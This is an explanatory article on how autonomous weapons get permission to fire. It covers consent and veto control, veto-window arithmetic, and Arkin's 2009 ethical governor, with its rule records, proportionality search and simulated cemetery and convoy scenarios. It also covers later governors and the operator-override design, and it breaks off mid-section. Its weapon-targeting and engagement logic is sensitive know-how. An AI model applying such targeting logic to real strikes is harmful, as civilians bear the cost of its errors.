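# Ethical governors and permission logic for autonomous weapons: engagement control and human override

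## How a weapon is given permission to fire

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) notes that this definition, which the US Department of Defense shares with many other states and campaign groups, includes missile interception systems, missiles that home in on enemy radars and even landmines. A weapon that a supervisor can stop is still autonomous if it can fire without the supervisor. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of certain "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has picked.

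Engagement control determines when an autonomous weapon may fire and who can stop it. Part of it is software, such as the ethical governor designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which checks each proposed use of force against coded rules and blocks any that would break them. Arkin writes in a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017) that the weapon also needs an order from a human commander before it may attack. The rest of engagement control consists of standing orders, time limits and the commands people give during an attack.

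### From detection to release

An engagement passes through five stages, and some weapons allow a sixth.

| Stage | What happens | Where control can act |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up an object | Limits on the area and hours of the search |
| Identify | Software or crew classify it as hostile, friendly, neutral or unknown | An operator corrects the label |
| Select | Software or a person picks it for attack | An operator strikes it off |
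| Authorise | A person or a coded check grants permission | The permission flag turns true; a timeout can turn it false again |
| Release | The weapon fires | The software reads the flag; a countdown can trigger release without an answer |
| Abort | Crew or software divert or destroy a munition in flight | An operator sends an abort command |

US joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the work differently, into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and puts the legal check in the "target" step. There, staff confirm that attacking the target would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no other restriction protects it. Because the facts behind a permission to fire can change within minutes, crews keep checking the target's identity throughout the engagement. If the sensors lose the target, the crew probably has to fix its position again.

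A permission-to-fire flag is a true-or-false value that must be true before the weapon can fire. The designer chooses what makes it true. It might be an operator's keypress for one target, a commander's order before launch for a whole class of targets, or a series of coded checks. The flag controls only the trigger. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) separate a weapon into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, and note that each can be automatic or not. Their example is the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, which finds targets through motion detectors while a person controls the trigger. If the targeting is wrong, the weapon can attack the wrong object even when the flag works correctly.

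A "timeout" can either end a permission to fire or trigger firing. In the first case, the permission lapses after, say, two minutes unless someone renews it, which guards against acting on outdated information. In the second, a countdown runs while the operator looks at the screen, and the weapon fires when it reaches zero.

Commands to stop also vary, and *FM 3-01* (2020), the US Army's manual for air and missile defence, distinguishes several. "Cease fire" halts the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in flight continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and under it crews must also stop missiles in flight from intercepting if that is technically possible. An operator who realises a second after launch that the target is an airliner would need this order. "Engage hold", which exists only for the Patriot and THAAD missile systems, prevents automatic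 engagement of one specified target while the system is in automatic mode.

### The rules behind the checks

Distinction is the legal duty to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Even allies differ over how to word it, and the United States entered a reservation to the definition in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack are the practical duties that go with both. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not lawful, which is the legal reason for wanting an abort command.

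Rules of engagement are orders from a military command that set when and how its units may use force. They can be stricter than the law, and commanders can change them during a campaign. In US air defence, the joint force commander approves them for the whole theatre, but they never remove the right of self-defence.

### Consent control and veto control

A weapon under consent control fires only if a human approves, while one under veto control fires unless a human stops it. People often call these "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" respectively, but usage varies. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, classifies on-the-loop weapons as "semi-autonomous", while the US definition counts them as autonomous.

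Consent control and veto control are levels 5 and 6 on a ten-level scale that engineers have used for decades. The scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. In a later wording of the scale, the computer at level 5 suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

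Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that approval and veto differ in kind, which the ten-step scale does not show because it places them only one step apart. When approval is required, the process cannot produce a decision without it, whereas under a veto the process runs to its end by default and the human can only divert it. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a necessary cause of an attack even when it has become routine, while a supervisor who watches closely and lets the attack proceed is not.

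Air defence units already use both arrangements between people. In what *FM 3-01* calls centralised control, a fire unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage. In decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two units from shooting at the same target. The manual recommends centralised control to minimise attacks on friendly aircraft, and decentralised control to raise the chance of hitting a hostile one as soon as it comes within range.

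Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, finds neither arrangement good enough. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts the scale to five levels for weapons:

1. A human deliberates about a target before any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects and a human must approve.
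4. A program selects and a human has limited time to veto.
5. A program selects and attacks alone.

Sharkey accepts the first level, accepts the second if the person has time to deliberate, and rejects the rest. The objection to mere approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. US officials, who do not support a ban on these weapons, concede much of this. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the US delegation to the UN talks said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes would exercise little judgement, if any. But Sharkey wants the human to do more of the thinking during the attack, whereas the US delegation holds that people can also exercise judgement through automation, by deciding beforehand how it will work.

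### When nobody answers

The default state is whether the weapon holds fire or proceeds when no command arrives. A consent system and a veto system can have the same screen, operator and button, but without a command the consent system holds fire and the veto system proceeds.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the operator answers in time in 60% of cases and, when answering, spots 80% of wrong targets and never rejects a right one. Under veto control, a wrong attack goes ahead if the operator fails to answer (40%) or answers but misses the mistake (20% of 60%, or 12%), so 52% of wrong attacks go ahead. Under consent control, only 12% go ahead, because an attack needs the operator's approval. However, 40% of right attacks are also stopped because the operator doesn't answer in time.

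| Illustrative operator | Wrong attacks that go ahead: veto | Wrong attacks that go ahead: consent | Right attacks lost: consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 60%, spots 80% | 52% | 12% | 40% |
| Answers 60%, spots 20% | 88% | 48% | 40% |
| Answers 100%, spots 80% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

If *a* is the share of requests that the operator answers and *d* the share of wrong targets that the operator then spots, wrong attacks go ahead at a rate of 1 − *ad* under veto control and *a*(1 − *d*) under consent control. Subtract one from the other and *d* drops out, leaving 1 − *a*. The gap between the two arrangements is exactly the share of requests that nobody answers, and better training in recognising targets will not shrink it. The second row shows the limit of consent control: an operator who approves almost everything lets nearly half of the wrong attacks through, gate or no gate. (The sums assume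 that people perform equally well under both arrangements, which is generous to both.)

Whether losing 40% of right attacks is too much depends on the consequences of losing one. If 50 of 1,000 requests concern wrong targets, moving from veto to consent control prevents 20 wrong attacks and forfeits 380 right ones. For a drone hunting trucks, a forfeited attack is usually a missed opportunity, but for a ship under missile fire, it may mean losing the ship.

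Sharkey objects to veto control on legal grounds, arguing that attack by default undermines the presumptions that protect civilians. The law of war treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but under veto control a weapon fires when its countdown ends, even if doubt remains. The objection seems right for people and vehicles on the ground, but weaker for a warhead on a ballistic path. *FM 3-01* makes a similar distinction. Ballistic missiles have a distinct flight profile, and crews generally consider them hostile, whereas friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type of aircraft. Firing by default is thus easiest to defend where identification is nearly certain, but automatic systems sometimes encounter objects other than the targets their designers had in mind, as Patriot crews found in 2003.

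Defaults also apply to identification. Air defence commanders can set one of three statuses. Under "weapons hold", the strictest, units fire only in self-defence or on orders from a proper higher authority. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Units may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight", even when the evidence is the same.

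A unit that loses all contact with headquarters also has a default, which the manual calls autonomous operations. The unit's commander takes full responsibility and continues under the existing rules of engagement, the last weapons status and earlier directives. "Autonomous" here refers to a human crew acting on its own. When a weapon loses communication with its remote operator, known as a lost link, it has no commander aboard to take over, so its designers must set the default beforehand. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, a weapon whose engagement exceeds its limits of time or area must break off or get further operator input before continuing.

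### How long a veto lasts

A veto is worth something only if the operator has time to use it. The window is the time until the last useful shot, minus the time that the system needs to classify the object and display it, minus the time that a person needs to react:

veto window = (detection range − last useful range) ÷ speed − classification − display − reaction

If radar detects a missile at 20 km and the defenders must engage it by the time it is 5 km away, a missile flying at 300 metres a second leaves them 50 seconds. Suppose classification takes 15 seconds, display takes 3, and the operator takes 7 to notice the alert and reach the button (all invented figures). That leaves 25 seconds to think, or about six seconds per missile if four arrive together. A single missile at 900 metres a second covers the same 15 km in under 17 seconds, less than the 25 needed for those steps, so the operator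 cannot press the button in time even though it still works.

*Warfare* names the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as weapons that may allow human control, even though a person monitors and reacts far more slowly than the machine. *FM 3-01* exempts units that defend against rockets and small drones from the usual chain of authorisation, which is too slow for those engagements, and delegates the decision to the lowest level that the rules allow.

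Designers can lengthen the window somewhat by having the weapon detect threats earlier or wait until the last useful moment to fire. If the crew can destroy an interceptor in flight, its flight time also extends the window. Many attacks are less urgent. A parked launcher may stay put for an hour, and *JP 3-60* has planners estimate how long they have to attack a target, which it calls the "window of vulnerability". The need for speed, which is a good argument for veto control in missile defence, is therefore a poor argument for using it in weapons that hunt such targets.

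When the window is zero or less, human control has to come earlier. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake. It acts too fast for a driver to correct, but a person can adjust its sensitivity in advance. The equivalent for a weapon is to set the area, hours and kinds of target before anyone switches it on.

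## Arkin's ethical governor: the 2009 prototype

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology used a simulation to demonstrate an ethical governor for an armed drone. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that Arkin's laboratory is generally credited with the first working system to reason explicitly about ethics. The designers published the governor's rule format, algorithms and weapon figures, so a reader can trace by hand why it permits or blocks a given attack.

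### Origins

Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. This was far less than any of Arkin's earlier Defense Department grants, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM, where Arkin calls the idea "a hard sell". The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), gives two aims: to survey opinion on lethal robots, and to build the laws of war and rules of engagement into a robot's controller.

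In the survey, 56% of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, and 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

The second aim came from a low opinion of how people behave in combat. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot need not shoot early to protect itself and does not act from anger or revenge. The article cites a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating noncombatants and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. These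 figures are good evidence that soldiers break the rules, but they don't show whether software would follow them. The governor was a first attempt to find out.

### Where the governor sits

The name comes from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the engine's speed steady by closing the steam valve as the engine sped up and opening it as the engine slowed down. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that the software is likewise meant to keep a machine within set bounds, in this case ethical ones.

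The robot's controller has a planner, which works out the mission, and a reactive part, which turns sensor readings directly into actions. The governor sits between the controller and the hardware it commands, including the weapons. Its designers describe it as a "bolt-on component" and a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before any use of lethal force. Because the governor examines only the proposed action, engineers could also attach it to a robot without a planner.

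In the designers' notation, ρ is the controller's proposed response. If ρ belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, and the weapon does nothing. Otherwise the governor allows ρ. After a block, the governor reports to the planner and the operator which rule the attack would have broken, so that either can look for another way to do the job.

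The governor was the last of several safeguards in Arkin's plans. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin describes another component that builds ethical limits into each of the robot's behaviours, so that the controller proposes fewer unlawful attacks. For the demonstration, the designers instead set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so all of the restraint had to come from the governor.

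### How it stores a rule

Each rule is a data record that the designers call a constraint. The table shows the fields and values of the constraint that later protects the cemetery.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The body of law or orders behind it | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether it applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for people to read | Cultural proximity prohibition |
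| Full description | The rule in words | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Classification | Sorts rules by principle, such as proportionality | Left out of the published example |
| Logical form | The condition that the software evaluates | Target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark |

Once the software knows whether a rule is a prohibition or an obligation, only the rule's active flag and logical form affect whether it blocks an attack. The descriptions let the governor give an operator a readable reason. The software cannot check that the logical form matches the full description, so the person who translates the law into logic has to get it right, for example by choosing a distance for "near".

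The governor keeps its rules in two stores. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and the military's standing rules of engagement, which apply on every mission. Changing the laws of war stored there requires two-key permission, meaning two authorised people must act separately. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.

All the obligations are in the short-term store. The laws of war supply only prohibitions, because they restrict attacks and never require one. An obligation to fire can come only from the mission's orders, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

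### The constraint algorithm

Whenever the controller proposes an attack, the governor assembles its evidence afresh. It turns sensor data, mission limits and outside intelligence into short true-or-false statements, such as "target within kill zone" (the area where the mission's orders allow attacks). It then goes through these steps:

1. **Preconditions.** The loop runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility.
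2. **Identification.** The sensors must have identified the target with enough certainty. If they have not, the governor reports its status and starts again.
3. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must come out false. If one comes out true, the governor blocks the attack, reports the reason and asks for a new plan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it instead tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
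4. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must come out true. If none does, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
5. **Proportionality.** The governor searches for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm within the limit for that target.
6. **Engagement.** The weapon fires, and the governor reports.

The published 2009 loop goes from step 5 to step 6 with no line for a failed search, although the separate search procedure can return a failure and block the attack. Arkin and colleagues published a later version that adds the missing branch.

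In step 2, the sensors assign each object a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty, λ. Planners set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission. If τ for enemy tanks is 0.95 and the sensors classify an object as one with a certainty of 0.90, the robot may not attack it, though it can move to get a better view.

If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibited conditions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, the whole test is:

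fire only if (λ ≥ τ) and not (F₁ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or … or Oₙ) and the harm is proportionate

The governor therefore blocks even an attack that breaks no rule, unless the orders require it. Suppose the drone spots an enemy supply truck parked alone inside the kill zone. A human pilot might be free to attack it or leave it, but if the mission's obligations cover only convoys and tanks, the governor blocks the attack. It holds fire by default, and with no obligations loaded it would never release a weapon.

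If someone leaves an obligation off its list, the drone passes up a lawful target, but a missing prohibition can't stop an unlawful attack, because the governor treats anything not forbidden as lawful. The obligation test limits the damage, since a missing prohibition matters only for targets that the drone's orders tell it to attack, but those are the targets it will meet most often.

### The proportionality algorithm

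Once an attack has passed the first four steps, the governor has to choose a weapon and a place to release it. The designers say this choice follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. Under this principle, attackers must not intend harm to civilians and must also try to reduce it as far as possible.

The procedure begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It considers the release positions from which that weapon would succeed, discards any that would break a prohibition, and picks the remaining position with the lowest estimated "carnage". Carnage covers damage to buildings and casualties of every kind, though the pseudo-code doesn't specify how to weigh these against one another. If the estimate is acceptable given the target's importance, the governor returns that weapon and position. If not, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon.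 When no weapons are left, it returns a failure and the robot holds fire.

The designers made up the weapon figures. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
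| GBU-12 bomb (500 lb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

In every row, the radius for civilians is twice the radius for combatants, which builds in some caution. The bomb's radius of harm to civilians is 100 times the Hellfire's, so it covers 10,000 times the area (more than a square kilometre, compared with about 117 square metres). But the bomb is also four and a half times as likely to destroy the convoy.

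To decide how much harm is acceptable, the governor looks up the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), in another invented table:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
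| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Arkin told Weng that a human assigns the necessity score. Choosing that score involves much of the judgement about proportionality. The table sets no limit on harm for a target with a score of 5, because it permits harm up to "high", its top category. The legal ban on excessive harm still applies to such targets.

The governor tests a less powerful weapon only if the more powerful one has failed, and it minimises harm only among the release positions of the weapon it is testing. If the bomb's best position would probably kill one civilian and the table allows "low" damage, the governor drops the bomb without calculating whether a Hellfire would have killed nobody. This falls short of double intention, which requires the least harm, not just an acceptable amount.

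Starting with the strongest weapon makes some sense, because a missile that misses may need a second shot and gives the convoy time to scatter, perhaps towards more civilians. But the published figures also suggest an option between the bomb and a single missile, which is to fire several missiles. If each Hellfire had an independent 20% chance of success, four of them would destroy the convoy 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and the total area in which they could harm civilians would be less than a two-thousandth of the bomb's. A commander might accept or refuse that trade-off, but the algorithm never presents it. Comparing all the weapons before choosing one would have required only a small change to the code.

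### The cemetery and the convoy

The designers tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator for robot missions. Their published account describes two scenarios. In both, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a fixed route over two kill zones, looking for groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The targets have a low military necessity score of 2.

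In the first kill zone, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the controller orders an attack. The evidence is that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is inside the kill zone and is close to a cultural landmark (the designers count the cemetery as one). Both conditions of the cultural prohibition are met, so the governor blocks the attack, passes the reason to the planner and lets the drone fly on. The proportionality search never runs, and a necessity score of 5 would have made no difference, because the table is used only after an attack has passed every prohibition.

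Arkin and colleagues loosely based this scenario on a real event, apparently one in Afghanistan in July 2006. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reports that US forces considered bombing more than 100 insurgents but held back after realising that they were in a cemetery, probably burying their dead. NBC News said that the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. However, defense officials had repeatedly refused to promise that troops would always avoid religious and cultural sites, because militants take cover in them. The governor's prohibition makes no exception for such cases, so someone would have to switch off or rewrite the constraint before the system could fire at a gunman behind a gravestone.

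In the second kill zone, the drone identifies an enemy convoy. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the order to engage convoys creates the obligation, so the governor starts the proportionality search with the GBU-12.

Some release positions would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Others would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a target of this importance. The bomb has a combatant radius of 1,000 feet, so it can land well to one side of the convoy and still destroy the vehicles. The search finds a release position that leaves both buildings standing. No position would entirely remove the risk to civilians. The governor approves the position it found, and the drone releases the bomb, possibly killing the people in the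 taxi.

The designers present this as the governor working properly, and it was by its own table, which allows low collateral damage for a target scored at 2. If someone had scored the convoy at 1 and the order to engage had still applied, the risk to the taxi would have ruled out the bomb. The governor would then have moved on to the Hellfires, whose 20-foot radius might have spared the passengers. So a less important target could have led to a safer attack with a weapon already on board.

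The designers' claim that both buildings are safe is also doubtful. They base it on the buildings being outside the 500-foot radius for structural damage, but a building could be outside that radius and still be well inside the 2,000-foot radius where harm to civilians is expected according to the same figures. The designers do not say how far away the buildings are, and the only possible deaths they mention are in the taxi.

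### What the simulations tested

In the two scenarios, the logic ran as its designers intended. A coded prohibition stopped an attack that the controller had ordered, and the search moved a bomb away from a hospital. Arkin fairly describes the tests as a check of feasibility. The designers chose the scenarios and invented the numbers. The published account reports no error rate or comparison with human crews, and it offers no evidence on whether the governor would reduce civilian deaths in a real campaign.

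The largest gap is target identification. The designers call it "a major assumption" that a robot can tell targets apart accurately, and with a known uncertainty, in the confusion of battle. Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supply the necessary information in advance. In the cemetery scenario, the simulation provides the fact that the people below the drone are soldiers. In the real case, US forces watched the group for a long time before concluding that it was in a cemetery and likely holding a funeral.

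If the sensors mistake farmers for soldiers with high certainty, the governor treats the statement "target is discriminated" as true. If the farmers are also in the kill zone, no landmark is near and the orders are to engage groups of soldiers, every later check passes. The design allows for outside intelligence, which might contradict the sensors. A map can show where a hospital or a cemetery is, but not who is a combatant. The scenarios test the rules about places much more than the rules about people.

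Arkin and colleagues admit that identification at this level is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expect machines to outperform people eventually, thanks to faster processing, more kinds of sensor and networks that combine many viewpoints. Better sensors will help with a tank behind trees, but less with an unarmed man who was fighting an hour ago, because his status depends on facts that no camera can capture. Arkin elsewhere calls the work "very preliminary" and lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

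Arkin proposed keeping the missions narrow. Arkin told Weng that the system should capture only the laws of war that matter for one task, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. Arkin would also use it only in intense fighting between states, not in modern counter-insurgency. That restriction is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with the cemetery scenario, which was apparently modelled on an incident in a counter-insurgency war. The designers also left machine learning out of the military version because they feared that a robot in the field would start to generalise about whom it could attack.

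### Guilt as a number

Ulam and Arkin soon added a component for attacks that go wrong, the "ethical adaptor". After each attack it compares the damage observed with the damage the governor had predicted. If the real damage is worse by more than a set margin, it raises a variable called guilt. (Arkin and colleagues are careful to add that the robot feels nothing.) The increase is:

guilt = a(β − θ)

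Here β is an arbitrarily weighted sum of friendly casualties, civilian casualties and damage beyond what the target's importance allowed, and θ is a threshold set at the start of the mission. The factor a ranges from 0 to 1 and can be smaller on important missions, so the same mistake adds less guilt.

The robot's guilt level can only rise during a mission, unless an operator intervenes. As the level passes successive thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it loses them all until a review after the mission, but it can still fly reconnaissance. In the designers' example, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no serious damage to buildings, but the strike kills two civilians and badly damages a nearby building.

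The governor tries the strongest weapon first. The adaptor partly compensates for this by removing the bombs before the missiles, but only after a bomb has done more harm than predicted. If the governor had predicted the deaths of the passengers in the taxi, the comparison would have found no error, and the drone would have kept its second bomb.

### From the battlefield to the clinic

The army project ended around 2010. Arkin told Weng that the prototype was never intended for use in the field, though others were welcome to use its core ideas. Arkin did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use them, and told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in a project "get little or no feedback".

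Arkin's laboratory reused the design in health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so that a patient looks blank or indifferent and the relationship with a caregiver suffers. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for a robot that attends sessions between the two and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk. The governor's four prohibitions are against yelling, foul language, interrupting and withdrawing into silence. Its two obligations are that the patient stays until the session ends and that everyone remains safe.

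The military governor's only positive output was to set the permission-to-fire flag to true. The clinical governor is a mediator and needs different responses to shouting and to silence, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each with its own action. If no rule applies, the conversation continues, whereas the military governor withholds permission to fire by default.

The evidence is also far easier to obtain. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's normal volume in the first few minutes, then waits for speech that stays a set margin above that level for a set time. A pressure sensor in the seat shows whether the patient has left. Shim and Arkin picked their six rules partly because a robot could detect violations of them, but the designers of a governor for war could not choose rules on that basis. According to the project's web page, *Intervening Ethical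 Governor*, the team later put the system on a humanoid robot, filmed it intervening and interviewed people aged 60 or over about whether it had responded appropriately.

### Later governors

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, took up the idea of a separate component that checks a robot's plans, which they credit to Arkin. Their robot simulates the outcome of each possible action before choosing one. They used formal verification, which proves properties of a program instead of testing examples. One such property is that the robot enters a hole only if every alternative also ends with the robot in the hole, or with a person in the hole or in a collision. Such a proof covers all the cases in the model, unlike tests on two hand-picked scenarios. Like the governor's logic, it relies on the robot perceiving the hole and the person correctly.

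Several governors from 2026 replace some of the hand-written logic with learning. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) uses a language model to compute a risk score from a description of a robot arm's task. If the score exceeds a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose. The approach doesn't need a written rule for each danger, but the model wrongly passed 419 of 1,285 unsafe descriptions, about a third. The arm was tested only in simulation. These errors are also harder to trace than a missing prohibition, which anyone can find by reading the written rules.

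Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, keep the moral reasoning in explicit logic but place it before the choice of action. One module works out which types of action are permissible, another picks the most useful action among them, and a guard enforces the result. Their example is an AI therapy assistant. They doubt that anyone can write a complete set of rules in advance, so a human adviser corrects the system case by case and gives reasons, which the system uses to extend its rules. This would help with forgotten prohibitions if the early mistakes were tolerable, but a weapon's first correction might come after a fatal attack.

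Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, name Arkin's governor among their closest antecedents and place GRACE in the same line. They object that governors judge actions singly or over short plans, while many acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable course. If risking one civilian counted as "low", ten such attacks would each pass the 2009 table at a necessity of 2, and the governor would not add up the risks. Batzorig and colleagues keep a running total of deviations from the norms, which they call "mechanical guilt". They also replace the veto with the smallest correction that brings an action closer to the norms. That works for steering a vehicle, but firing is all or nothing. Their formula also weighs violations against staying close to the original plan, whereas Arkin's prohibitions are absolute.

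Coded rules of engagement also appear in newer military proposals, though these may not derive from Arkin's. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose tying each AI system to a legally responsible person and checking its acts in real time against legal instruments that a computer can evaluate, which in defence would include the mission plan. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which a language model makes decisions for a military checkpoint and a separate component checks them against written rules. Lethal force requires sensor evidence of hostile intent, and if intent is ambiguous, the system defaults to defensive monitoring. Another rule, marked critical, prevents operators from overriding the rules of engagement, whereas Arkin's design allowed them to do so if two people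 signed.

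## The permission-to-fire flag and the operator's override

Arkin's governor starts checking attacks only after someone has accepted responsibility for the mission. A companion program, the responsibility advisor, obtains that acceptance before launch and manages any later attempt to overrule the governor. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan published the design in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* in 2009, partly in reply to critics who argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Their solution is to have people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage of the weapon's use.

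The operator accepts responsibility when authorising a mission, and anyone who overrides a rule during the mission accepts it again. Whoever writes the rules of engagement is responsible for their wording, and whoever turns them into code for the translation. The design also checks that only military personnel control the weapon, because even well-trained civilian operators have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

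### From login to typed name

The prototype takes the operator through five steps before a mission:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. A server checks whether they may run the mission.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a library that a commander has already screened. They can compare missions, read a mission's history or rehearse it in simulation.
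3. The advisor shows the mission's obligations (the orders that require the weapon to fire) one at a time and in plain language. The operator has to accept each one, and then sees news reports of related incidents with the laws that applied.
4. The advisor shows any prohibition that someone has added or changed since the operator's training. The operator has to accept these too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

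Operators review every obligation on every mission because the obligations are the only grounds on which the weapon may fire. They learn the prohibitions in training and afterwards see only changes to them. An operator who trained two years ago could therefore authorise a flight over a city full of mosques without a reminder of the rule on cultural property. But if the advisor repeated every prohibition before every flight, many operators would probably click through them without reading.

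The full design includes more than the prototype provided. The explanations should show how the weapon establishes military necessity, decides who is a combatant and works out a proportionate response. The operator should also see expert ethicists' opinions of similar past missions and confirm having read them.

Even then, the operator would not learn how often the weapon gets these things wrong. A person who accepts the order "Enemy convoys must be engaged" and types their name also takes responsibility for the weapon's errors, but may have no idea whether its sensors mistake one bus in ten for a military truck, or one in ten thousand.

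Later proposals would give the person who signs more information. *Meaningful human command* (2023) describes an "advance control directive", a document that would list the weapon's vulnerabilities and the terrain and weather it can cope with. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibility for the autonomous functions from the commander's responsibility for the behaviour they authorise. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission and scoring it before deployment. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. The scheme is at an early stage, but an operator would learn more about the risk from such a score than from additional written rules.

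### Four settings of one flag

During the mission, the governor sets the permission-to-fire flag to true or false, and the operator can reverse that setting. The final flag is the exclusive OR of the governor's setting and the operator's override, so it is true when exactly one of them is true.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final flag | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The governor blocks the attack and nobody objects |
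| False | True | True | The operator releases an attack that the governor blocked |
| True | False | True | The governor permits the attack and nobody objects |
| True | True | False | The operator stops an attack that the governor permitted |

An override value of "true" stops the weapon in the last row but releases it in the second. In the Communications of the ACM article *Ethical Robots*, Arkin calls stopping the weapon a negative override and releasing it a positive override, and compares the negative one to "a big red button".

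### One person to stop, two to release

The two overrides use the same formula, but Arkin and colleagues wanted very different procedures for them. A single operator can stop an attack immediately from the console. The advisor should show which obligations the operator is neglecting, but the operator doesn't have to read anything before the weapon loses its permission to fire.

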